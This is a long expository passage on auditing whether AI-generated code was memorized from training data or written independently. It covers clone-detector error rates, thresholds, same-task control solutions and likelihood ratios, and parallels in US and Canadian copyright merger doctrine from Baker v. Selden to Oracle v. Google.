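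GPT-4-turbo identified 91% of the equivalent pairs, but only 74% of the pairs it labelled equivalent actually were. Those two figures imply that it also labelled about 46% of the non-equivalent pairs as equivalent. Llama 2 labelled every pair equivalent. Further training on 1,755 pairs raised GPT-3.5's precision from 69% to 84% and left its recall almost unchanged. The training and test pairs came from the same collection, so that gain may not carry over to other kinds of function.

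These models are several generations old, and current ones would surely do better. The choice of non-matches still matters a great deal, because a detector that never flags a linked list as a match for a magic square can have a high false positive rate on programs that are similar but don't match.

Much of the research on language models as clone detectors has used human-written code, as Zhang and Saber (2025) point out in *Exploring the Boundaries Between LLM Code Clone Detection and Code Similarity Assessment*. But an audit of model output needs a detector that works on AI-written code.

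### Quick measures compared with running the code

Meeus and colleagues provide such a test. Because execution testing is slow, they checked whether quicker measures would give the same results. They used 4,510 Python functions from OLMo-3-32B's training data for which execution testing was conclusive. The model's completion was equivalent to the original in 89 cases, or 1.97%. The other 4,421 completions are attempts at the same function from the same prompt, so they are much harder to distinguish from matches than unrelated programs would be.

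For each measure, the researchers set the threshold to produce a chosen false positive rate and counted how many of the 89 equivalent completions the measure detected. The table shows some of the 17 measures they tried.

| Measure | Caught at 0.1% false positives | At 1% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU (shared token runs) | 15% | 29% | 60% |
| Edit similarity | 17% | 26% | 57% |
| Longest shared substring | 20% | 26% | 58% |
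| CodeBLEU, equal weights | 15% | 34% | 60% |
| TSED (tree edit distance) | 3% | 30% | 57% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 4% | 27% | 56% |
| Llama 3.3 judge, semantic-similarity prompt | 28% | 60% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge, grammar prompt | 20% | 37% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge, equivalence prompt | 49% | 68% | 83% |

At a 1% false positive rate, comparing trees or embeddings was hardly better than comparing text. The model judges did best, but their results depended heavily on the prompt. Sonnet 4.6 caught 37% of positives when asked for a similarity score "by grammar parsing structure", and 68% when asked whether the functions would give the same outputs for the same inputs. It makes sense that the second prompt was better at predicting the result of an execution test.

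The 68% is probably too high an estimate for other code. It is the best of 17 results on only 89 positive cases, with a 95% confidence interval from 58% to 78%. The researchers ran only the Llama judges on five further data sets (more Python, plus C, Java, Rust and Go). The best of those judges detected between 26% and 41% of the positive cases at the same false positive rate, compared with 60% on the first set.

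Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which was also one of the seven models with a perfect AUC on the 2018 programs, had an AUC of 0.81 here. Two of the published examples show why its AUC was lower. In one, a completion builds a web address for a translation service, but uses the wrong range of random numbers and a different address format. It matched the original on none of the test inputs, yet its embedding similarity was 0.98. In the other, a completion calculates prices for four payment methods. It matched on every input, but its embedding similarity was only 0.94. Any similarity threshold low enough to accept the payment function would therefore also accept the incorrect web address code.

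The execution verdicts also contain errors. When a different agent, running on GPT-5.5, repeated the test, its scores had a correlation of 0.79 with the originals. Execution can also be too strict. OLMo reproduced almost word for word a function that fetches book ratings, but it wrote a variable name where the original had a secret access key, and the execution score was zero. If a detector flags this completion, the flag counts as a false alarm, even though the completion is strong evidence of memorization.

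### How often a flag is right

Non-matches vastly outnumber matches in this data, so even a 1% false positive rate produces a lot of false alarms. Take 10,000 functions like these. About 197 completions are equivalent to the original and 9,803 are not. The best judge flags 68% of the 197, which is 134, and 1% of the 9,803, which is 98. Of its 232 flags, 134 are right, or about 58%. In general, if *p* is the share of true cases,

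$$\text{precision} = \frac{p \times \text{TPR}}{p \times \text{TPR} + (1-p) \times \text{FPR}}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. A text measure that catches 28% of the true cases produces 55 correct flags and the same 98 false ones, so about 36% of its flags are right.

A stricter threshold greatly improves precision. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the best judge produces about 97 correct flags and 10 false ones, a precision of 91%, but it misses half of the true cases. At a false positive rate of 10%, precision drops to 14%. The 91% figure is uncertain because 0.1% of 4,421 completions is only four or five false alarms.

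Precision also depends on the share of true cases, which an auditor usually doesn't know. Meeus and colleagues prompted the model with the openings of functions from its own training data. In ordinary use, an output is presumably much less likely to be equivalent to one particular file. If only 0.2% of completions were true cases, about 12% of the best judge's flags would be correct at a 1% false positive rate. Nobody can do this calculation for the screen that Anthropic uses to look for memorized benchmark answers, because its error rates are unmeasured.

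A correct flag means that the two functions behave the same, but not that the model memorized one of them. OLMo-3-32B produced equivalent completions for 8.1% of the C functions, and the reference model, which may already have been trained on some of this code, did so for up to 6.3%. Many of the correct flags would therefore have appeared without the extra training, so the 58% is not the probability of memorization.

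### Why thresholds do not carry over

A score threshold for counting code as copied can work well on one collection of programs and poorly on another. Krinke and Ragkhitwetsagul chose the best threshold for one embedding model on BigCloneBench and applied it to the other collections. They scored the results with a correlation coefficient that is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. On a collection from the Google Code Jam contest, the coefficient was 0.94 with that collection's own best threshold and 0.31 with the BigCloneBench threshold. On the 2018 programs, it fell from 1.00 to 0.36. The coefficient stayed above 0.9 on three collections, but an auditor couldn't have known in advance which ones.

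That was the same model and the same score throughout. Studies of AI-written code use different scores, and their thresholds have different origins.

Bifolco and colleagues ignored any match shorter than 20 tokens. They call the choice "quite controversial" and note that earlier studies used anything from 20 to 50. The default minimums of the tools in the 2018 comparison vary more, from 9 tokens for JPlag to 50 for CCFinderX and 100 for iClones. The tools also define tokens differently, so these numbers aren't in the same unit. The 20-token minimum made Bifolco and colleagues miss some real matches in Python and Ruby, where a useful snippet can be very short. One Java snippet met the minimum and had a 100% clone match, but their annotators judged that it did not come from the linked page, because some names, literals and comments differed.

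Colombo, Mariani and colleagues (2025), in *On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code*, asked GPT-4 to write about 7,000 Java methods from copyleft projects, five times each, and compared the answers with the originals using JPlag. They set the similarity threshold at 0.70 after inspecting a selection of answers and finding that most of those above it looked suspicious. Given only a method's signature and description, GPT-4 produced at least one answer above the threshold for 3.35% of the methods. When the prompt also contained the rest of the class, it did so for 19.5%. With a threshold of 0.90, their counts give about 1.4% and 11.4%.

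Code that looks suspicious to a reader may still be convergent. Programmers working independently would also write more similar answers if they could see the rest of a class, because they could tell from it which names, helper functions and conventions to use. Colombo and colleagues had no same-task controls to show how much more similar. In their leading example, a method called `minimumBribes`, the model's answer scored 1.0 and even printed the same message, "Too chaotic". The name and the message both come from an exercise on the practice site HackerRank that huge numbers of people have solved. The model had very likely met the exercise in training, but the match is poor evidence that it copied this particular project.

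Meeus and colleagues took their BLEU threshold of 0.75 for near-verbatim copies from earlier work on memorized prose. Code has more obligatory syntax than prose, so unrelated authors may reach a given BLEU score more easily. Small changes to a threshold can also reclassify borderline cases. One completion, which simulates dust spreading across a grid, scored 0.75 on BLEU and 0.70 on execution, so it counts as a textual copy that does not behave like the original. With an execution threshold of 0.7 instead of 0.8, it would have counted as a match on both measures.

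A threshold is easier to defend if an auditor collects independent solutions to the same task, scores their similarity to the original, and chooses a value that few of the scores exceed. That value would apply only to that task and detector, so the auditor would have to repeat the work for a task that gives programmers more or less freedom.

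## How far a problem dictates its code

Some tasks leave programmers so little freedom that two people working independently will write the same code. The narrowness of a problem is the chance that two independent solvers write matching code. It depends on how closely the code has to match and on who the solvers are. Students from one course probably write more similar code than programmers from ten different companies.

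Suppose 60% of solvers write version A of a function, 30% write version B and 10% write version C. The chance that two of them match is

$$0.6^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.46$$

The likelihood ratio depends on the chance that an independent solver writes the particular version the model wrote, which is 0.6 for A and 0.1 for C. If a model that had memorized the code would always reproduce it, a match with A gives a ratio of about 1.7 and a match with C gives 10. A match can therefore be informative even on a fairly narrow problem if the version is unusual.

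### What limits the choices

The required behaviour is the most obvious constraint, as in the averaging function. The language's grammar adds more, such as the `def` and colon in the first line of a Python function. Library interfaces are just as strict. A Java programmer who splits text with `StringTokenizer` has to get each piece through the class's methods, usually `hasMoreTokens` and `nextToken`.

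Performance requirements can rule out correct solutions. A program can check a list for duplicates by comparing every pair of items. That works for a hundred items, but ten million would take about 50 trillion comparisons, so the programmer will have to sort the list or use a set.

Convention makes a choice common without forcing it. Most programmers call a loop counter `i`, but the loop would run just as well with `k`. For a single choice, whether the cause is convention or necessity hardly affects the likelihood ratio, because a match on a name that 98% of programmers use is almost no evidence of copying. But a long program contains many conventional choices, and a match on all of them is less likely than a match on any one.

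A free choice can also force later parts of the code. Nobody has to use `StringTokenizer`, but anyone who does will write much the same loop. If two programs share both the class and the loop, the match is closer to one coincidence than to two.

*An Embedding-Based Approach for Identifying LLM-Generated Code in Student Assignments* (Gacek, 2025) describes an assignment that has both kinds of element. Fungi spread from tree to tree, and the function must return how many trees a given fungus infects. The assignment fixed the function's parameters, and the spreading rule strongly suggests breadth-first search, which explores a network one step at a time. GPT-4o and a student who worked without AI both used that method. GPT-4o recorded each tree's fungus in a list called `owner` and counted the entries at the end. The student kept a running count for each fungus and marked the infected trees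 in a list called `discovered`.

Gacek scored submissions by their embedding similarity to AI-written solutions. A submission that contained only the function's definition, with no code inside, still scored about 0.60 out of 1.

### What people write independently

Gabel and Su (2010), in *A Study of the Uniqueness of Source Code*, measured how much of a typical program already exists elsewhere. They collected 420 million lines of C, C++ and Java from about 6,000 projects and split the code into tokens, the words and symbols of each language. They then chose a sequence length and marked every token in a project that was part of a sequence of that length also found in another project. They left out import lines, header files, duplicate files and files with the same name, to measure coincidence rather than copying.

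The table gives the share of tokens marked in the median project, as a range across the three languages.

| Length of run | Approximate lines | Exact matches | Matches if names may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 tokens | 1 | 55–70% | 98% |
| 20 tokens | 3 | 3–10% | 48–72% |
| 35 tokens | 5 | 1–4% | 10–23% |
| 77 tokens | 11 | 0–2% | 2–5% |
| 120 tokens | 17 | 0–1% | 1–3% |

When differences in names were ignored, almost every line in these projects had a match elsewhere, but almost no 17-line passage did. Gabel and Su think the remaining long matches are mostly deliberate copies. At shorter lengths, they attribute much of the gap between the two columns to coincidence.

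These percentages don't measure narrowness, because a token counts if *anyone* in the collection wrote the same run. If a fragment had a one-in-a-million chance of matching at any given line, a search through 420 million lines would find about 420 matches. A current model's training data probably contains hundreds of times as much code as this collection, so a search there would find even more. An auditor therefore learns very little from finding three lines of a model's output somewhere on GitHub.

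Shared interfaces produce longer coincidental matches in code. In *Cloning by accident*, Al-Ekram, Kapser and colleagues (2005) looked for copied code among nine text editors and among eight window managers, the programs that draw and arrange windows on a screen. They expected programmers in the same field to have borrowed from one another but found little evidence of it. They did find a significant number of what they called accidental clones, code that was similar because the programs had to follow the same precise steps when using a library.

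Juergens, Deissenboeck and Hummel (2010), in *Code Similarities Beyond Copy & Paste*, gave about 400 computer science students the same specification to see how often complete solutions match. In small supervised teams, the students wrote a Java function to split a string of email addresses and sort the valid ones from the invalid ones. The teams had the same function signature and the same tests, and 109 of their programs passed. The programs were 8 to 55 statements long.

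The researchers ran two clone detectors with settings so lenient that they expected many false alarms. The better one matched fewer than 1% of pairs as complete clones and fewer than 10% even in part, although it could process only 50 of the programs. The researchers then compared 55 pairs by hand, and all but four differed in algorithm or data structure. Even to split the string into addresses, the students used Java's `split` method, the `StringTokenizer` class and at least three hand-written loops. *How are functionally similar code clones syntactically different?* repeated the exercise with contest programs and found further differences in class design, in input and output, and in the libraries used.

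These findings are consistent with each other because small chances of divergence add up over the length of a program. Suppose two programmers would agree on each line with probability 0.9. They would agree on all of a five-line fragment 59% of the time, but on all of a 30-line program only 4% of the time. Where a library requires particular lines, the probability for each line is close to 1, and matches can be much longer. The email programs also had to match one another, whereas Gabel and Su's fragments could match anything in an enormous collection.

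### What models write

Code leaves a language model fewer open decisions than prose does. The usual measure of this is entropy, which is zero when only one next token is possible and rises as more tokens become plausible. *Uncovering LLM-Generated Code* (Ye, Du and colleagues, 2025) estimated the entropy of tokens in existing code using an older model, Llama-13B. More than 70% of the tokens had an entropy below 1, roughly the uncertainty of choosing between two or three equally likely options. The paper attributes this to code's strict grammar.

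Low entropy does not prove that the problem forced a token, though, because a model also assigns high probability to tokens that are common by convention or memorized from a particular file. A model that had memorized the forty-line retry function would reproduce it with low entropy throughout, including at the 1,370 milliseconds.

Boilerplate has the same ambiguity. *Data Hound* defines it as code that is repetitive, necessary and concentrated in one place. Minkov searched 80,465 Java files that used any of eight common interfaces and found boilerplate in about 21% of them. The share ranged from 2% to about half, depending on the interface. Three small models predicted boilerplate more accurately than other code, which Minkov attributes to partial memorization. In the memorization test, the models saw 64 tokens and had to produce the next 16 exactly. Up to 16% of the samples passed and also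 appeared in a known training collection. But if the code is necessary, a model could often complete it correctly without remembering any particular copy.

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, tried to avoid this problem by counting only long exact matches. They rejected the fuzzy matching that researchers had used for prose because it could flag sequences that are part of the programming language. A length requirement removes most accidental matches of a line or two, but long boilerplate can still pass.

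Models' complete solutions resemble one another more than those comparisons might suggest. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used CodeBLEU to compare 12 models' solutions to 224 contest problems. In C++, solutions from the same model had an average similarity of 0.76, and solutions from different models 0.55. Changing the style of prompt barely affected the scores, even when the prompt asked for something unconventional. Repeated answers from one model are therefore a poor guide to how much solutions by different programmers would vary.

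Pooling solutions from different models adds less variety than one might expect. *DivAlgo* (Jangra and Muresan, 2026) sampled 50 solutions from each of 24 models for 1,000 contest problems and measured variety with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different solutions in a set. The score is 1 if all the solutions are the same and equals the number of solutions if they have nothing in common. For versions A, B and C above, it would be about 2.5 if the three were completely unlike one another.

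Human solutions scored 14.27 on average, and those of the most varied model scored 4.84. Combining the solutions of all 24 models raised the score only to 6.69. Approaches that were more popular among people also tended to be more common in the models' solutions, with a correlation of 0.695. Jangra and Muresan conclude that different models "share an algorithmic prior", meaning that they tend toward similar algorithms from the start. Their benchmark includes only problems to which people had submitted clearly different solutions, so the gap between people and models may be smaller on problems that allow fewer approaches.

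*UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) proposes three explanations for the resemblance between models: overlapping training data, similar architectures, and contest problems with few valid approaches. Only the last is about the problem limiting the code. The human solutions in *DivAlgo* suggest that it can't be the whole explanation, because people solved the same problems in far more varied ways than models did.

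Models' solutions can resemble one another without resembling any particular person's. In *code_transformed* (2025), models given only a contest problem wrote solutions quite unlike the human one. According to *PROBE* (2026), models' solutions also become less similar to the human reference as problems get harder.

The differences are very large for whole programs. *ProgramBench* (2026) had models rebuild existing programs from scratch in any language, and they chose the original's language in half of the runs. Rebuilt programs that passed at least 75% of the tests had medians of 1,173 lines and 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines and 15 files for the originals.

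### Estimating the chance of a match

An auditor can estimate the chance of a coincidental match on a particular task by collecting control solutions to that task. The auditor lists the free choices in the suspect code, records the share of controls that contain each one, and multiplies the shares. Parts that the problem forces have a share of 1, so they don't affect the product.

Suppose a model receives the first line of this function and writes the rest, and the result matches a published file:

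```python
def top_words(text, n):
    counts = {}
    for word in text.split():
        counts[word] = counts.get(word, 0) + 1
    return sorted(counts, key=counts.get, reverse=True)[:n]
```

The function returns the *n* most frequent words in a text. The auditor collects 100 independent solutions and finds the following shares, which are invented:

| Free choice | Share of solutions |
|---|---|
| Calls each word `word` | 0.9 |
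| Splits the text without first storing the list of words | 0.8 |
| Ranks the words with `sorted` | 0.6 |
| Counts in an ordinary dictionary instead of Python's ready-made `Counter` | 0.5 |
| Calls the collection of counts `counts` | 0.3 |

If the choices are independent, the chance that a solver makes all five is

$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.6 \times 0.5 \times 0.3 \approx 0.065$$

If a model that had memorized the function would always reproduce it, the likelihood ratio is 1 / 0.065, or about 15. Starting odds of 1 to 9 then become about 15 to 9, which raises the probability of memorization from 10% to about 63%. If the model would reproduce the function only half the time, the ratio is about 8 and the probability is about 46%.

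The auditor has to give the control solvers the same information the model had. If the prompt had already contained the line `counts = {}`, the last two choices would no longer be free and the ratio would fall to about 2. Even incidental details can matter. Jangra and Muresan cite experiments in which cues such as a team name or a colour theme changed which algorithm a model chose.

The auditor should also write down the choices before checking which ones match. Someone who starts from the similarities will tend to overlook the differences, and a function that shares five choices with a published file can differ from it in ten others.

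### When the choices are not independent

Multiplying the shares assumes that one choice doesn't affect another, but two of the five choices here are closely connected. A `Counter` has a built-in method for finding the most common items, but an ordinary dictionary doesn't. Suppose all the solvers who used a dictionary also used `sorted`. The chance of making both choices is then 0.5 instead of 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5). The full product rises to 0.108, and the likelihood ratio drops from 15 to about 9.

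Conventions also often come in groups, so multiplying their frequencies can understate the chance of a coincidental match. If two programs share 30 conventional choices, each found in 95% of programs, multiplication gives a 21% chance. The real chance is much higher if one style guide or automatic formatter settled most of those choices at once.

The correct calculation uses conditional shares. The auditor finds the share of solvers who chose a dictionary, then the share of *those* solvers who used `sorted`, and so on. Each step leaves fewer solutions to count. For a short function, counting complete matches directly is easier, since a 0.108 chance of a complete match would produce about 11 in a sample of 100.

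Direct counting works poorly when matches are rare. If none of 100 solutions matches, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3%. If the memorizing model always reproduces the code, the likelihood ratio is then at least about 33. To support a ratio in the thousands, the auditor needs thousands of solutions or has to rely on multiplication, which requires an independence assumption that a smaller sample can't fully test.

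### Finding solvers who are independent

The solvers must also be independent of one another and of the code under suspicion. Lack of independence has been a problem in N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program and the system uses the majority output. If two versions each fail on 10% of inputs independently, they should fail together on 1%. Nogueira and colleagues cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which versions written by human teams failed together more often than independence would predict.

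Their own results for models were similar. On ordinary tests, an average of 66% of pairs of programs for a problem shared significantly more failures than they would have if they failed independently. A majority vote among five programs raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, only 44% of the improvement expected with independent failures. Part of the overlap arises because some tests are harder than others, but the result is still a reason not to treat a dozen models as a dozen unrelated programmers.

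The most serious risk for an audit is that the control models trained on the same file. Suppose the true chance of writing `top_words` in this form is 0.065, but the control models recite the original in 20% of their solutions. The auditor would then see a match rate of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.065, or about 25%. The likelihood ratio would fall from 15 to 4, making memorized code look much more like a convergent solution than it should.

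Using human solvers as controls avoids that error but can introduce the opposite one. The denominator of the ratio is the chance that *this model* would write the code without having memorized it, and models' solutions vary less than people's. If half of all programmers use a popular approach but the model would use it 90% of the time without having memorized the code, comparing the model with people makes a match on that approach look almost twice as informative as it is.

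It is also getting harder to find people who work without AI. In *Like Taking the Path of Least Resistance* (2026), programmers who used a language model produced solutions to algorithmic tasks that were 45% closer together than those of unassisted programmers. On open-ended design tasks, the assisted solutions were as varied as the unassisted ones. In Gacek's survey of 50 computer science students, 94% said they used language models for programming tasks. Human controls should therefore come from supervised sessions or before AI assistants became common.

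A reference model comes closest to the right control, because it has similar habits and did not train on the code in question. An auditor without one can calculate the ratio with both human and model controls. If the ratios are 15 and 4, that range gives a rough idea of the uncertainty, although the true value could lie outside it.

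## The merger doctrine and what it filters out

Courts were separating the forced parts of a work from its author's free choices long before language models existed. Copyright protects an author's expression of an idea but not the idea itself. When an idea can be expressed in only one or a few ways, protecting the expression would also give its first author control over the idea. Courts then say that the expression has merged with the idea, and they protect neither.

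### From ledger sheets to subroutines

The doctrine goes back to the US Supreme Court's 1879 decision in *Baker v. Selden*. Selden had copyrighted a book that explained a bookkeeping system and contained blank forms for using it. Baker published ledger sheets with nearly the same ruled lines and headings. The Court ruled for Baker because the copyright did not cover the system and nobody could use the system without forms like these.

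The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, applied this reasoning to software in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.* (Walker, 1992). The opinion, usually called *Altai*, denies protection to parts of a program that are "necessarily incidental to its function". It draws on a 1979 report by CONTU, a commission that Congress set up to study copyright and new technology. CONTU concluded that programmers can use instructions from a copyrighted program without infringing if those instructions are the only and essential means of accomplishing a task.

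Whether an idea has few expressions or many depends on how broadly a court describes it. In *Whelan v. Jaslow* (1986), another appeals court treated a whole program as having a single idea, the efficient management of a dental laboratory. Such a program can be written in a great many ways, so almost nothing in it would merge. Walker objected that every subroutine has its own idea. A description can also be too narrow. If the idea is "add one to `left`", then `left += 1` is close to the only way to express it in Python, and by that standard nearly every line of every program merges.

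An auditor has the same problem when deciding what task a model was solving. The prompt "Write a scheduling program" leaves nearly every choice open, while a prompt that specifies each function leaves very few.

### The *Altai* test on a small program

Computer Associates sold a program that scheduled jobs on IBM mainframes. One component, ADAPTER, translated the program's requests for whichever operating system the customer used. A programmer named Claude Arney took ADAPTER's source code with him when he went to work for a competitor, Altai. About 30% of the code in Altai's equivalent component, OSCAR, came from ADAPTER.

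Altai's managers apparently learned of this only when Computer Associates sued. They locked Arney's copy away and had eight other programmers rewrite the affected code from a description of the operating system's services. Altai accepted liability for the original OSCAR. The appeal was about the rewrite, which contained none of ADAPTER's code, though Computer Associates claimed it still had ADAPTER's structure.

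To decide how much of a program's structure copyright protects, the court set out a three-step test: abstraction, filtration and comparison. The following invented program controls a swimming pool turnstile and is small enough to take through all three steps.

```python
def run_gate(scans, members, gate):
    known = set(members)
    for line in scans:
        card, hour = line.split(";")
        if not luhn_ok(card):
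            gate.send("E2")
        elif card not in known:
            gate.send("E7")
        else:
            gate.send("OK")
            gate.show(greeting(card, int(hour)))

def luhn_ok(card):
    total = 0
    for i, ch in enumerate(reversed(card)):
        d = int(ch)
        if i % 2 == 1:
            d = d * 2 - 9 if d > 4 else d * 2
        total += d
    return total % 10 == 0

def greeting(card, hour):
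    if hour < 9:
        return "Early otter!"
    return "Lane " + str(int(card[-2:]) % 6 + 1) + " misses you"
```

**Abstraction.** The court works backwards from the code to the program's purpose and describes the program at each level on the way:

1. the individual instructions;
2. three functions, which run the gate, check a card number and choose a greeting;
3. a procedure that rejects malformed numbers, rejects unknown cards, and admits and greets members;
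4. the purpose of letting members into the pool.

The purpose is an idea, so copyright doesn't protect it. The lower levels mix ideas with expression, and the court has to separate them.

**Filtration.** At each level, the court removes whatever copyright does not protect. Walker names three grounds for removal besides an element's being an idea.

The first is efficiency. If the pool has 40,000 members, searching a list could take 40,000 comparisons per swimmer, while Python finds a card in a set almost immediately. A dictionary would work too, but merger applies even if there are two or three practical options. The court therefore removes `set(members)`.

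The court next removes elements dictated by external constraints. Walker's list of these constraints includes the computer's hardware, compatibility with other programs, manufacturers' standards, the demands of the customer's industry and widely accepted programming practices. Here, the turnstile's manufacturer decided that the card reader sends a number and an hour separated by a semicolon, and that the gate accepts `E2`, `E7` and `OK`, so the court removes those elements. Lawyers call this ground *scènes à faire*, after the stock scenes that a subject practically requires. Walker's example is a lawsuit over works about the Hindenburg disaster, which could all include a German beer hall without infringing.

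The court also removes material in the public domain. `luhn_ok` performs a standard check for mistyped card numbers. If the pool's programmer took the function from a collection whose author had given up all rights to it, anyone can use it, including the pool's competitors. Code does not enter the public domain just because it is on a public website, and most open-source code is under copyright.

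**Comparison.** Only `greeting` and a few ordinary names remain. Greeting early swimmers is an idea that a competitor is free to use, but the otter and the odd rule that turns a card number into a lane are expression. The court asks whether the competitor copied any of this expression and how important it is to the pool's program as a whole. A competing program with its own greetings would probably not infringe, even if the other 19 lines matched. If it also displayed "Early otter!", a court might still consider the greeting too minor to matter.

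In *Altai* itself, little was left after filtration. The operating system determined which services both programs requested, and the similar flow charts followed from the nature of the work. The few parameter lists and macros that remained weren't important enough to make the rewrite infringing.

It is doubtful that different judges would filter the same program consistently. Butler (1992), in *Pragmatism in Software Copyright*, criticised the opinion soon after it appeared for failing to establish a coherent doctrine. Walker himself quoted an earlier judge's remark that nobody would ever be able to fix the boundary between idea and expression. The auditor's problem is a little easier, because counting independent solutions can settle part of it.

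### NEC's clean room

A federal judge in California considered evidence of this kind in *NEC v. Intel*, decided in 1989. The dispute was over microcode, the low-level instructions inside a processor that carry out its ordinary machine instructions. NEC made chips compatible with Intel's 8086 and 8088, and Intel accused it of copying their microcode. NEC had seen that microcode, because it had reverse engineered it. As the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported, NEC argued that the hardware had forced any similarities, while Intel pointed to similar errors in both versions.

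For the lawsuit, NEC commissioned a third version from an engineer who worked in a clean room, meaning without access to Intel's microcode or NEC's. The engineer programmed the same hardware to the same specifications, and the result also resembled Intel's microcode in places. According to the trade site Smarter MSP, the court found the clean-room version "persuasive evidence" that NEC had not infringed. Tech Monitor reports that Judge William Gray ruled that copyright protects microcode, but that Intel had failed to prove infringement.

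In model-auditing terms, the clean-room version was a same-task control. If the only control contains a feature, an auditor can say with 95% confidence only that at least 5% of independent solvers would include it. That caps the feature's likelihood ratio at 20, and a ratio that high could still point to copying. NEC's control was more informative because microcode consists of many short routines, each of which provides another comparison, although the same engineer wrote them all. A control also explains only the similarities that appear in it, so Intel's point about errors needed a separate answer.

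### Copied code, excused and unexcused

Merger worked quite differently in *Lexmark v. Static Control* (2004). Lexmark put a chip on its toner cartridges containing a tiny program that estimated how much toner was left. For one line of printers, the program was 37 bytes long. Static Control sold chips to companies that refilled cartridges, and its chips contained an exact copy of the program.

The printer calculated a check value from the program's bytes and refused to work if the value was wrong. Static Control's expert testified that the company had no practical way to make a different program pass. The trial judge had blocked sales of the chips, partly because Lexmark could have written the program in other ways. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, lifted the order, reasoning that alternatives count only if they are feasible in practice and that the program was probably working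 as a lock-out code. This was a preliminary ruling on who was likely to win. Static Control's bytes matched because it had copied them, but the court thought the copying was probably allowed.

The copying of `rangeCheck` had the opposite outcome. This nine-line function was part of the dispute between Oracle, which had acquired the Java language along with its creator, Sun, and Google, which had used parts of Java in Android. The function checks that a requested stretch of a list lies within the list:

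```java
private static void rangeCheck(int arrayLen, int fromIndex, int toIndex) {
    if (fromIndex > toIndex)
        throw new IllegalArgumentException("fromIndex(" + fromIndex +
                   ") > toIndex(" + toIndex+")");
    if (fromIndex < 0)
        throw new ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException(fromIndex);
    if (toIndex > arrayLen)
        throw new ArrayIndexOutOfBoundsException(toIndex);
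}
```

Java's public documentation for sorting part of a list gives the names `fromIndex` and `toIndex` and the type of error for each case. That mainly leaves the function's name, the order of the checks and the format of the first message. Suppose a third of independent programmers would choose the same name, a third the same order and a fifth the same format. If those choices are independent, one programmer in 45 would make all three, so the match would be moderate evidence of copying.

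The trial judge, William Alsup, who had taken up programming himself, remarked in court that he had written code like this a hundred times. But the nine lines in Android did come from Java. Joshua Bloch had written them at Sun, moved to Google and used them again in a sorting routine that later went into Android. A jury found infringement in 2012, and the Federal Circuit upheld the verdict in 2014, rejecting Google's argument that the lines were too trivial to count. Bloch's career was much stronger evidence of where the lines came from than the text was.

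Canadian courts recognise merger too. In *Delrina v. Triolet* (2002), a programmer who had worked on Delrina's software for monitoring Hewlett-Packard computers later wrote a competing product. The Ontario Court of Appeal upheld a ruling for the programmer and his new company. It accepted that copyright does not protect expression when an idea can be expressed in only one or very few ways. As in *NEC*, the defendant had seen the original, so the main issue was where the similarities came from.

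### What evaluators can borrow

Evaluators can filter out forced parts much as a court does. A model's program will send `E2` for a malformed card number whether the model recites the pool program or writes its own version, because the turnstile accepts no other code. A match on that element is about equally likely either way, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. Walker likewise wrote that efficient structure "may as likely" suggest independent creation as copying, and he told courts to disregard it.

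However, courts also remove elements that an evaluator should keep. If there are two equally good ways to write something, merger can exclude both. An evaluator still learns a little from seeing which one the model chose. If half of independent solvers would choose each option, a match has a ratio of 2 for a model that would always reproduce the original. Ten such matches, if the choices are independent, have a ratio of

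$$2^{10} = 1{,}024$$

Deleting all ten would discard strong evidence, so an evaluator should weight such elements by how common they are among independent solvers instead of removing them.

Evaluators also need to treat public-domain code differently than courts do. A court removes `luhn_ok` because everyone has the right to copy it, which has nothing to do with whether someone did. If the function included a strange comment and a model reproduced that comment word for word, the model would almost certainly have memorized the function, though not necessarily from the pool's file. A court might also dismiss "Early otter!" as unimportant to the program, but an evaluator would probably find it the most useful string in the file.

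Filtering out a forced part makes sense only if an independent solver could have worked it out from the information available. Lexmark's printer accepted only certain bytes, so any working chip from Static Control had to contain them. But if a model produced the same 37 bytes when asked only for a compatible chip, the match would be very strong evidence of exposure, because someone who had never seen the program would have almost no chance of producing them.

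Another difference is whose options count. Besides `rangeCheck`, Google had copied Java's declarations, the lines that give each function's name and inputs. The trial judge held that Google had no choice, because a program that calls `Math.max` works only if the function has exactly that name. The Federal Circuit disagreed, holding that merger depends on the options the original author had when writing the code, and Java's designers could have chosen a name like `Arith.larger`. The Supreme Court ruled for Google in 2021 on fair use grounds. It assumed for the sake of argument that copyright covered the declarations, so it did not settle the merger question.

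An evaluator has to consider the solver's options rather than the original author's. If the task is to write a library that works with existing Java programs, a match on `Math.max` is not evidence of memorization, however many names Java's designers could have chosen. Conversely, if a programmer in 1985 packed two settings into one byte because the machine had almost no memory, a court applying the Federal Circuit's rule might find that the trick had merged with its idea. But a model writing for a modern computer could use two variables, so reproducing the trick would be evidence of memorization.

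For the same reason, an evaluator can't infer from a court's verdict on merger whether the model memorized the code. The Federal Circuit treated merger as a defence to infringement, so a defendant can admit to copying and still rely on it. An evaluator who reasons that a court would excuse the code, and that the model must therefore have written it independently, would be wrong about Lexmark's toner program. Nor does the infringement verdict on `rangeCheck` mean that every program with a similar function copied it. Courts establish copying separately, for example through evidence that the defendant had access to the original and that the similarities are striking.

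### AI-generated code in court

The best-known lawsuit over AI-generated code hasn't reached any of these questions. In 2022, a group of programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over the coding assistants Copilot and Codex. They complained that the assistants sometimes reproduced their code without the author's name, copyright notice or licence terms. Their main claim relied on section 1202(b) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which prohibits the intentional removal or alteration of such information.

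The district court dismissed that claim in 2024 because the outputs in the complaint were not identical to the programmers' code. Sinatra (2024) explains in *How a 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos* that the work from which someone allegedly removed the information has to be identical to the original. The court then let the programmers appeal that point before the rest of the case ended.

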